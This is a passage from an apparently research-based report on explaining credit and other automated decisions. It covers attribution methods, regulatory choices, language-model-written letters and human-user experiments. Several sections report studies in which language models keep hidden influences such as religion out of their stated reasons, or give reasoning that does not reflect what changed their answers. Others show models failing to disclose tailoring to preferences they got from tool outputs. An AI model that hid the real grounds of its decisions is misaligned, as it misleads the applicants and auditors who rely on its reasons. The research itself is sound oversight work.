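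A lender that chooses a model therefore also chooses many of the reasons it will give applicants. It might choose a model simply because it predicts slightly better. It might also notice that letters based on one model would mention sex while letters based on another would mention marital status, and choose between them for that reason. An auditor would need the rejected models to detect this, and decision records do not normally contain them.

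Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each person, which is the average rank correlation between the explanations from all the candidate models that agree on the decision. When the score from four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time. When the score was below 0.5, the fifth model agreed 34% of the time. The thresholds came from the same data as these results, so they may work less well on other data.

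The study recommends that when the score is low, an organisation should send the case to a human and not present any single model's explanation as the official reason. Human review may be sensible, but an American lender could not withhold its reasons because of a low score. Under Regulation B, those reasons must be the factors the lender actually considered. A low score casts doubt on whether those factors are the best guide to who will default, but it gives no reason to doubt that they led this lender to refuse. The score would be more useful earlier, when the lender is still choosing a model and could prefer one whose reasons are stable.

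### Choosing between conflicting tests

Shanklin and colleagues try to explain why tests of faithfulness conflict. They build a model with four features and a score of 20, and give three explanations of that score. Each explanation does best on a different test.

| | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score lost if only the two top features remain (lower is better) | Score lost if the two top features go (higher is better) |
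|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Explanation B | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Explanation C | 28 | 14 | 19 |

They argue that this is not a measurement error that better tests would remove. A letter that lists debt and missed payments leaves its claim about them unclear. It could mean that the woman would have scored much higher without them, or that they would have been enough to lower the score of an otherwise good application. Each test checks one such claim. More broadly, a 2026 position paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues lists poorly specified evaluation goals among the basic weaknesses of research on explanations.

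Shanklin and colleagues break eight existing tests down into three choices: which changes to the input the auditor tries, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They justify each choice by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. They apply this approach to the Wells Fargo procedure for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices. In effect, that procedure takes many different groups of the applicant's factors and replaces their values with those of an approved applicant. A notice does well if the applicant's predicted risk falls most when the groups contain more of the reasons it names.

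The legal purpose of a notice is to show applicants where they fell short of approval. This favours replacing their factors with those of a reference applicant near the cut-off. The bank's own illustration used a much stronger profile, better than three-quarters of applicants on every feature.

The purpose does not determine how to treat joint effects, so a lender using the Shapley rule must still explain why dividing them evenly should matter more than alerting the applicant to a harmful error. Shanklin and colleagues leave the other two choices, about good responses and combining results, to future work.

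Their approach could probably settle a little more than they claim. Regulation B does not require the letter to say how much each factor counted, so a test such as infidelity, which grades each factor's exact share, measures something the applicant never sees. A test of whether the letter names the right factors is more relevant.

### When disagreement is not an error

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey respond to studies of disagreement between explanation methods by arguing that many methods differ because they answer different questions. They give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1 in the case being explained. Two ways of dividing the credit between the features are both correct, because they compare the case with different references. If both features are 0 in the reference, each gets half the credit, but if the first is already 1, the second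 gets all of it.

The same applies to what they call the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent. When debt and income are correlated, averaging over all applicants' debts can give very different shares from averaging over the debts of people with similar incomes. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between methods reveals something about the model only if the methods share these choices.

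The results of Krishna and colleagues offer some support for the idea that much of the disagreement between explanation methods comes from differences in definition. Among methods that use a model's gradients, meaning how steeply its output changes with each feature, some pairs consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed. The plain gradient agreed with a smoothed version of itself but disagreed with methods that also multiply by the size of the feature or its distance from a reference.

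Sarpong and Commey propose a four-step protocol for investigating a disagreement. For example, two auditors might both compute Shapley shares for the woman, but one finds that her main problem was debt and the other finds that it was missed payments.

1. They check that they are explaining the same output and using the same features. One might have explained the score and the other the yes-or-no decision, or one might have split missed payments by length of delay.
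2. They compare their value functions and references. Here they find the cause. One used the approved applicant with 700 points, and the other used the one with 650, who has the same debt as the woman.
3. They measure the error in their calculations by repeating them with more samples. This matters even after they agree on the 700-point reference, because debt then leads missed payments by only five points, and a small sampling error could reverse the order.
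4. Only if a difference remains do they report a real disagreement.

The protocol would prevent many false alarms, but it helps the auditors more than the applicant. She receives one letter, based on a reference the lender chose. Even if two answers are both correct, she still does not know which she should have received. The reply also does not refute most of the March study. Those comparisons mostly used the same kind of explanation on different models, so the differences cannot all come from the explanation method.

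### What a regulator would have to fix

Two auditors who examine the same refusal will reliably get the same reasons only if someone has made these choices for them. Sarpong and Commey list ten items that researchers should report, including the reference, the value function and the number of samples. A regulator would have to go further and prescribe most of them. The rules below are examples of what it could require.

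| Choice | A possible rule | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Explain the score, before the lender applies the cut-off | One auditor explains the score and another the probability of default, and the order changes |
| Features | Treat all late-payment counts as one factor | One letter uses three of its four places for late payments |
| Reference | Average over everyone approved within 20 points of the cut-off last year | Debt is the main reason in one report and absent from another |
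| Absent features | Fill them in from the reference applicants' own records | Correlated features exchange credit |
| Joint effects | Divide them by the Shapley rule | The auditors rank the same factors differently |
| Calculation | Compute exactly, or fix the sample size and random seed | Close reasons change places by chance |
| Test | Replacing the named factors must improve the score at least as much as replacing any other set of the same size | Each auditor picks a test that the letter passes |

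Some of these rules would conflict. In the earlier example from Shanklin and colleagues, where a short credit history and heavy credit use add risk only together, the Shapley rule selects late payments and inquiries as the two reasons. Replacing those two lowers the risk by 5.5 units, but replacing late payments and heavy credit use would lower it by 7, so the letter would fail the test in the last row. The regulator would have to change either the rule for joint effects or the test. If it kept the test, it would also need a way to break ties, because replacing late payments and short credit history would also lower the risk by 7.

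American law is much less detailed. The commentary to Regulation B lets lenders choose the reference against which an applicant is compared, and it does not specify a test of whether the explanation matches the model. Tighter rules would make it harder for a lender to pick a convenient explanation, but the lender could still choose a model that produces one. A regulator could limit this by requiring lenders to keep the best models they rejected and report how often the main reason for a refusal would have been different under those models.

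## Decisions made or explained by language models

A language model writes text by predicting one word after another. A lender can use one in several ways. It can keep its scoring model and have the language model turn the Shapley shares into a letter. It can give the language model the whole application and have it both decide and write the reasons. Or it can run the language model as an agent that looks up documents and uses other software over several steps before approving or refusing the applicant.

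If a language model only writes the letter explaining a decision, an auditor can compare the letter with each factor's calculated share in that decision. If the model also makes the decision, there are no such shares, and the explanation comes from the model being explained. An AI agent may also refuse someone because of a document that person has never seen.

### What the record has to hold

All three uses need more than the decision record for a scoring model.

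| Use of the language model | What the lender adds to the record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the letter | The full prompt, the model version and settings, the draft, and any edits by staff | Whether the letter matches the shares |
| Making the decision | The full prompt with every document in it, the model version and settings, and the whole output, including any reasoning | Whether changing one fact changes the decision |
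| Working as an agent | The same for every step, plus each search or other tool call, the text that came back, and any approval by staff | Which step brought in the fact behind the refusal |

The lender should store the text of each document an agent retrieves, not just a link, because the document may change. SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI, so American banks have to design these records themselves, though Regulation B's record-keeping duty arguably covers whatever the agent retrieved.

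Even a complete record may not let the auditor reproduce the refusal. The scoring model gives the woman 555 points every time, but a language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely word, and at zero it never does. Lenders can't always choose zero. In the experiments for *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to run at a temperature of 1, while the other models ran at 0. Even at zero, small rounding differences between computers can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

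The record also has to name the model that produced each answer. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's apps automatically sent flagged prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company's programming tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Customers who connected their own software to Claude Fable 5 got a refusal instead, unless they had set up a fallback. A lender that kept only the answers could therefore attribute some decisions to the wrong model.

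An auditor should run the same case through the model many times and count the refusals. If the model refuses an applicant in 18 of 30 runs, the decision to refuse her depended partly on chance, and facts about her cannot fully explain it.

### When a language model writes the letter

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system of this kind and then checked what it wrote. They trained a credit model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and averaged its SHAP and LIME shares. They gave the four largest, with their signs, to phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft. The prompt also contained the applicant's details and asked for two or three sentences. They then applied three checks:

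- Membership: every feature in the text must be among the drivers in the prompt.
- Direction: the text may say that a feature raised the risk only if its share was positive.
- Coverage: the text must mention the largest driver.

The text they examined failed all three. The applicant was 34, earned $92,000 a year, rented a home and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model estimated a 94% risk of default, mainly because of the size of the loan, which contributed +0.33. Phi-2's explanation didn't mention the loan size. It attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, which had each slightly lowered the estimate, and to their housing, which had raised it.

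Pratama and Tseng describe this as reversing three of the four drivers in the prompt. But they report that age was not one of the four, so phi-2 could have contradicted at most two of the signs it received. They suspect that general associations, such as ventures being risky, outweighed the figures in the prompt. That is plausible, but they examined only one text, and phi-2 dates from 2023. The case shows that careful prompting does not guarantee an accurate letter, but it does not show how often letters are inaccurate.

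Passing on only four drivers also loses information. On average, the four largest accounted for 72.3% of the total absolute attribution, and reaching 80% typically took six. The omission did not cause the worst error here, because the loan amount was in the prompt. It would matter more to an applicant whose fifth-largest driver was recorded incorrectly. Any refusal letter that gives only four reasons has the same weakness.

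None of the three checks would catch a problem in the shares themselves. In this credit model, an earlier default ranked sixteenth of seventeen features because the loan grade already reflected it. A letter might therefore cite the grade and omit the default behind it. The letter would match the model, but an applicant whose default was recorded by mistake would have no reason to look for the error.

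In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five newer language models explain decisions about 400 people, such as refusals of credit or promotion. Each prompt contained the person's details and their three most important SHAP features. Some details led the models to make plausible but false statements, and those details were more common in some social groups, so the errors affected some groups more than others. When the prompt revealed a characteristic such as sex or age, the models also gave less explanation, or a more negative one, to groups that have a history of discrimination or that stereotypes link with worse results.

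A more accurate model removed the differences in accuracy, and leaving out the protected characteristics removed most of the other differences. Lenders can easily leave these characteristics out, since writing a letter about debt does not require knowing the applicant's sex.

Software can also do much of the checking. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts the rank, sign and value that a draft gives each feature, compares them with the SHAP table, and sends corrections back to the language model. But a letter can pass these checks and still be wrong. Suppose it told the woman with 555 points that debt and missed payments had lowered her score because she had struggled since losing her job. The features and their directions would be right, but the job loss would be invented.

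Pratama and Tseng recommend using a fixed template whenever a draft fails a check. An American lender might do better to use the template from the start, because Regulation B requires only the principal factors and each extra sentence could introduce an error. Generated text is more useful in the EU, where the explanation has to be intelligible to the person and a bare list may not be.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

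Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether this text reveals what influenced the answer by putting hints such as "the answer is C" into questions and checking whether the reasoning mentioned them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The paper also cites a warning that such tests can make the reasoning look less faithful than it is.

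*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. But a model can probably accept or reject a one-page loan application without writing out its reasoning first, so these findings give lenders little assurance that the reasoning it writes is faithful.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for hidden influences on language models' decisions about lending, hiring and university admissions. The lending test used 2,500 synthetic applications and seven models. They compared decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as religion. They counted an influence as hidden if it shifted decisions in one direction and appeared among the models' stated reasons in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

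Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar applicants from majority religions. Its responses mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Two other models approved formally worded applications 3 to 4 points more often, and five favoured women by up to 2.8 points.

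Some of these edits may have changed more than the researchers intended, which could even reverse a result. A hidden influence is not always improper, but American lenders are prohibited from considering religion. If religion changed a lending decision but the letter gave the debt ratio as the reason, the letter would be inaccurate under Regulation B, and the lender would see nothing wrong in the model's reasoning.

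Reading a model's reasoning more closely might not help much. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* compared the reasoning models gave when they answered the same question more than once. When the answers were opposite, the reasoning was still 96% as similar as when the answers agreed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to quit. Five other models then predicted how the first would answer a similar question, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as

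gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain from an explanation is the share of the predictors' errors that it removes, so raising their accuracy from 80% to 84% is a gain of 20%. The 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model's explanation of its own answer contains information that another model cannot supply. But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

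These results do not rule out hidden influences. High debt can explain most of a model's refusals even if religion decides a few in every hundred. An auditor can therefore learn something from many explanations together, but an applicant who receives a misleading one cannot tell that it is misleading.

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it refers to and running the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this test in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers replaced the labels "max" and "min" in the code with "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 runs, so the labels had almost certainly caused it. A full investigation of one behaviour cost about $1 to $2.

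An auditor could change an applicant's debt in the same way. Running each version of the application thirty times would reveal a large effect, but if the model rejects the application about half the time, a difference of up to 25 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The auditor would need to compare thousands of applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, to find an influence as small as 3.7 points.

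An explanation would also be of little use if a typing error could change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 64,800 cases in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. They took 200 texts from each of three collections of film reviews and news articles, altered each text in 18 ways, and tested six models on them. They identified the most important word in a text by removing one word at a time and measuring how far the model's confidence fell.

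The alterations changed the most important word in 47% of cases for two older models built to classify text, and in 12.5% for four models that generate text (versions of Llama and Qwen). The generating models were also at least fifty times larger, which may explain some of the difference. Some alterations deleted up to a fifth of the words, probably including the most important one in some cases, which forced the explanation to change. The study did not test the reasons that models write themselves. A lender can conclude from the study that newer models react less to typing errors, but a reason that stays the same can still be consistently wrong.

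### When the model works as an agent

An AI agent assessing a loan application can be influenced by information in an email or a database that neither the applicant nor the loan officer mentioned. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 models mentioned such influences in their reasoning. They asked the models about matters such as a local vote on resettling refugees and included signs of the user's political or ethical views. These signs appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and were either a summary of the user's views or only raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

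When an answer followed the user's views, all 15 models were less likely to state that they had tailored it if information about those views had come from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also disclosed the tailoring less often when they had to infer the views from raw material. This may be a serious problem for lenders, whose AI agents would often work from raw bank statements and correspondence.

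Instructing the models to name their sources did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four others. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models also left out more when the information came from the user.

Gema and colleagues then had a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and judge whether an answer had followed a preference. It ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one a little over 70% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Giving it the reasoning as well made no detectable difference when the information had come from a tool.

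The study did not involve loans, and the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves, so it does not show what agents would look up on their own. It is still a good reason to store what every tool returned. An auditor can then restart the agent at a particular step, leave out one document and see whether it still refuses the applicant. Repeating the search would be a weaker test because it might return different documents.

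### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations, which sometimes contradict the model's explanation of how it reached an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough estimate of the sum with a more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

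Circuit discovery is one way to look for the parts of a language model that do a particular task. A language model consists of components that pass numbers to one another. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 156 main components and 32,491 connections between them. An analyst chooses a task, such as completing "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The analyst then measures or estimates how much worse the model would do if the numbers passed along each connection were replaced, for example with those from a different sentence. The connections with the largest effects form the circuit. As with Shapley shares, the result depends on what replaces the original numbers and how the analyst measures the effect.

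In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether different analysts would reach the same conclusion from such circuits. He ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. He then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement of which layers of the model mattered most and how many components were involved, as a provider might do in its AI Act documentation.

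The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common one, from 41% of the settings, attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers. The second most common, from 28%, attributed it to a few components in the late layers. Two competent analysts could therefore give a regulator contradictory accounts of the same model. Even if everyone had to measure the effect in the same way, the statements would still differ in 59.4% of pairs.

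Mahale proposes that a provider should file such a statement only if

share of settings that give the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the amount of disagreement the regulator will accept. Even with α at 0.2, the most common statement would need an 80% share, about twice its actual share.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, versus 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the method finds something real. The study covers one small, old model and one simple task, and Mahale had not yet run a planned test on a second model. More than half of the usable settings also relied on the same measure of effect.

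Larger models may give more stable results, but even a perfectly stable finding about early layers would not show a refused applicant or a supervisor whether the model had relied on debt or on sex. Annex IV requires a description of a system's general logic, which a provider can write without identifying circuits.

Other tools translate a model's internal activity into readable words. Karvonen and colleagues gave three of these tools to another model and had it predict whether a change to the prompt would alter the first model's behaviour. It predicted no better with the tools than from the conversation alone, and the result held for predictors from two other companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for one tool, examined in more detail, the output explicitly identified that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour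 in only 0.6% of the cases where it was.

### Audit reports that cite the wrong evidence

Auditors may use language models to write their reports. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, examined whether such reports properly use evidence about a model's internal activity. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote 600 reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. For each report, it received the passage along with notes on the text, descriptions of another model's internal activity while reading the passage, or both. In one version, Yoo secretly took the descriptions from a different case.

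Reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. Of the 60 with the wrong internal evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. The model could evidently reach the right conclusion by reading the passage and then cite irrelevant material to support it. Only 3 of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The model cited almost as many items per report when the internal evidence was wrong (9.65) as when it was right (10.13), so the number of citations is a poor indicator of a report's quality.

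Correct internal evidence did not clearly help either. When it replaced the notes on the text, the score for how well reports tied their claims to the passage fell from 4.52 to 3.25. When the model received both, usefulness rose from 4.68 to 4.92, but misuse rose from 1.00 to 2.13. Reports with both drew on about seven times as much material as those with the notes alone, so the gain in usefulness may not have come from the internal evidence.

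The model that wrote these reports is much weaker than current ones, and the subject was policy texts rather than decisions about people. An audit firm can run a similar test on its own system by adding another applicant's record to a file. If the report cites that record to support its conclusion, a human auditor needs to check every citation.

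## Experiments and interviews with people who use explanations

Even an explanation that matches the model helps only if someone can use it. Researchers study this by giving people explanations and recording what they think and do. Some studies measure whether people like an explanation, and others measure whether they understand it, make better decisions with it, or notice a fault because of it. An explanation can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. For example, the woman with 555 points might like and understand a letter about her debt without finding out that the missed payments in her file belonged to someone else.

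### Loan officers who saw the algorithm's reasons

The most direct evidence about lending comes from a field experiment with loan officers, which Tian Lu of Arizona State University described in an interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The officers received recommendations from an accurate algorithm, and some could also see the main factors behind each recommendation.

Loan officers who saw the factors behind the algorithm's predictions did not overrule it much more often, but they chose better cases to overrule. They tended to disagree when the algorithm's reasons seemed inconsistent. For example, an officer might recheck the file after seeing a long record of punctual payments listed as a reason to predict default. As a result, the officers turned away fewer people who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who defaulted. Disagreeing too often made officers'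 decisions worse.

This result is encouraging because the participants were professionals working in their own field. But Lu gives no sample size or effect sizes in the interview, and he does not explain how the researchers knew which refused applicants would have repaid.

### Written rationales that persuade without helping

Explanations had a less welcome effect in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an experiment run with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners judged whether 48 entries to a global health challenge were good enough to go on to the next round. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: working alone, receiving a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or receiving a recommendation with a written rationale.

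Screeners who had GPT-4's advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Seeing a rationale for the advice made no difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or a failure on a criterion that screeners could check against facts. But when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a matter of judgment, screeners who saw a rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often. Experts were as easily swayed as the other screeners.

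The rationales did not make the decisions more accurate. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane and Boussioux (2025) analysed 3,002 decisions and concluded that the rationales increased reliance on the AI instead of strengthening the screeners' own judgment. In a conference abstract of that paper, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues reported that screeners did better with GPT-4 than without it, but no better with rationales than with recommendations alone.

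The newest version of the paper, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is more negative. It reports that only recommendations without rationales improved on unaided screening. Screeners who saw rationales wrongly rejected more entries and corrected fewer of GPT-4's mistakes. A rejection counted as wrong if an independent panel of experts would have let the entry through, since nobody could know which projects would eventually succeed.

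The two experiments may have had different results because they used different kinds of explanation. The loan officers saw factors taken from the algorithm, and a factor that conflicted with the recommendation could reveal a mistake. GPT-4 wrote its rationales to support its recommendations, so they probably contained fewer conflicts. If this is right, a bank would help its staff more by showing them a plain list of Shapley shares than by having a language model turn the list into a persuasive paragraph. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of explanation directly, though, and the results may also differ because loan applications are easier to check against facts than ideas for improving health care are.

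Other experiments suggest that fluent explanations can mislead. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that narratives from a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions, whether the predictions were right or wrong, and did not improve accuracy. DHInsights (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care doctors and lay people judged images of skin lesions. In some situations, adding explanations to the AI's prediction did more harm than good.

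*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes from the competition experiment that the safest choice is to withhold rationales from screeners. A lender could withhold them from its loan officers and still send the applicant her reasons. But an officer who sees only a score of 555 has little to check it against. Under California's rules, a review also does not count as real human involvement if the reviewer does not understand the output.

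### People who preferred not to know

The screeners had no choice about seeing the rationales. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested whether people would choose to see an explanation that might make them uncomfortable with a profitable decision.

*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,512 online participants acted as loan officers. They looked at pairs of unemployed people who had each asked a private American lender for $10,000. An AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or overrule it and fund both. The loans were real, and any response that Chan drew at random determined what the lender did.

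Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), lists three versions of the explanation. The first described in general terms how the model worked, the second added the financial factors behind the high risk score, using SHAP, and the third also included race and gender. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and others received $1 if the loan was repaid.

*Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, reports that participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to fund both borrowers when the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk. This was a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Roughly three-quarters of participants still followed the AI after learning that it had penalised someone for race or gender.

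In an earlier version of the paper, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. This second difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. Participants therefore seem to have avoided reasons that might have made it harder to pursue their bonus, rather than disliking explanations in general.

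Other people disapproved of those who accepted a biased recommendation when their pay depended on repayment. Participants who could reduce these people's earnings took 13.3% on average. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered.

Chan also found a less selfish reason for ignoring explanations. In a second experiment, participants predicted whether a borrower with a two-year gap in employment would repay. The AI had labelled the loan high-risk, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the cause. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years studying for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the AI had marked the borrower down for the gap, its label was probably wrong. The amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%, but it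 rose by 23.7% when a short tutorial took them through this reasoning.

The participants were not professional loan officers, and a one-dollar bonus is a poor substitute for a bank's incentives. The explanation told them about the bias, so the experiment tested their reaction to it rather than their ability to find it. The results still give lenders a good reason not to hide explanations behind an optional button, especially if staff earn more when loans perform well. Lenders could also note in the decision record whether the officer opened the explanation before confirming a refusal.

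### Helping people notice bias

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning about bias makes people fairer. Forty-eight lay people in the United States decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from real criminal records, balanced by race and sex. They made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The order of the three conditions varied.

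Participants were right about 60% of the time in every condition, as measured by whether the candidate had gone on to reoffend. But the average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates shrank from 27 percentage points to 17 with the recommendations, and to 11 with the charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer.

The number of decisions could explain most of this. A participant who judges four Black and four white candidates might easily get three right in one group and two in the other by luck, which is a gap of 25 points. With sixteen candidates in each group, luck tends to produce smaller gaps. If everyone were right 60% of the time for both groups, chance alone would give average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. The gaps Daish and colleagues found are very close to these, although they say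 they ruled out this problem with a simulation before the study.

They also found that refusals became more accurate. Of the people each participant refused parole, the share who had reoffended rose from an average of 45% to 63%. This may have a similar cause. Half the candidates had reoffended and 60% of decisions were right, so more than half of all refusals must have been right even when participants worked alone. The 45% average is probably lower because these percentages are erratic for participants who refused only a few people.

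The AI and its explanations were also simulated. The recommendations were right half the time by design, and a random number generator produced the charts, so participants could not have used the charts to find a real fault. Participants correctly answered 65% of questions about the amount of bias and 60% of those about its direction. They found the system harder to use with the charts, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 76 when they worked alone.

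Two studies of loan decisions came closer to testing whether lay people can spot a biased model. One of them, *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021), showed people a refused bank loan with either no explanation, a points table, Shapley values or a counterfactual. In some versions the decision was openly sexist. According to the study, none of these explanations would reveal unequal treatment if the model used features correlated with sex instead of sex itself.

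*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) used invented data in which an applicant's university was related to gender. Participants could see a notice about this relationship and another about the model's unequal results, and had to say which feature might have caused the bias. An applicant who reads "university" in her refusal letter has neither notice, so she would have to guess that university is related to gender and that the model's results are unequal.

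### Comparing types of explanation

Lenders can choose between attributions, rules and counterfactuals, but people's opinions of these are a poor guide to how well they work. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave 288 people eight practice cases with feedback, then asked them to approve or reject eight loan requests. Some participants had no AI, while others saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy, either alone or with one of four explanations: similar past cases, SHAP values, a rule, or three counterfactuals. The participants were lay people acting as lenders, so the study does not show how refused applicants would react.

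People who saw counterfactuals rated their explanations as harder to understand than people who saw SHAP values did. They also found the AI's prediction and confidence harder to understand than people who had no explanation. Yet their decisions were no worse. Both the counterfactual and SHAP groups were somewhat more accurate than people without AI. Neither difference met the strict threshold that Cau and Spano had set to account for multiple tests, though the counterfactual group came closer.

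A further analysis suggests that the counterfactuals helped mainly when the model was wrong. It was wrong about three of the eight loans, so it was less accurate than the 83% participants had been told. Cau and Spano report that counterfactuals increased reliance on correct predictions, but their figures for reliance and accuracy are consistent only if most of the effect was on the wrong ones. People with counterfactuals had more than twice the odds of deciding those three loans correctly compared with people without AI, and did about equally well on the other five. This would be valuable, since catching mistakes is the main reason to have a human check a model. But the result comes from three loans and an unplanned analysis, so someone should repeat it with more cases.

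The model's stated confidence had a clearer effect. Participants followed the model much more often when its confidence was high, and found those decisions easier. A bank that displays a confidence figure next to an explanation should therefore make sure the figure is accurate, because it may influence staff more than the explanation does.

*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) measured only which explanations people preferred. For approved loans, they preferred a ranking of the most important factors to a counterfactual, which makes sense because someone who has the loan has little use for advice on how to change the decision. For refused loans, preferences did not differ significantly between the three formats tested.

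Computer scientists often rate counterfactuals without asking people, by counting how many features change or measuring how far the suggested case is from the original. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such metrics with the opinions of 167 people. The participants rated 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, judging whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

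Only one metric was clearly related to the overall ratings. It compares how close the suggested case is to real cases with the new result and to real cases with other results. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.31, so it accounted for less than a tenth of their variation between explanations. The other six metrics had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. Combining the metrics did not help much, and most of the statistical models that Liedeker and colleagues tried predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average would.

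People had opposite preferences for different topics, which the weak overall figures partly hide. For mushrooms, they preferred counterfactuals with fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, they gave higher ratings to counterfactuals that covered more of the features important to the model. The study did not include loans, so a lender that always sends the shortest counterfactual is relying on a preference that people may not have for loan decisions. With only 25 to 30 explanations per topic, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, but a metric would need to be strongly related to people's ratings to replace asking them.

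The five ratings were also so closely correlated that Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one score. People who found an explanation satisfying usually also called it understandable and plausible. A lender that asks customers whether they understood their refusal letter may therefore mostly learn whether they liked it. It would learn more by asking what they would change before applying again and checking their answers against the model.

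### What legal experts made of the explanations

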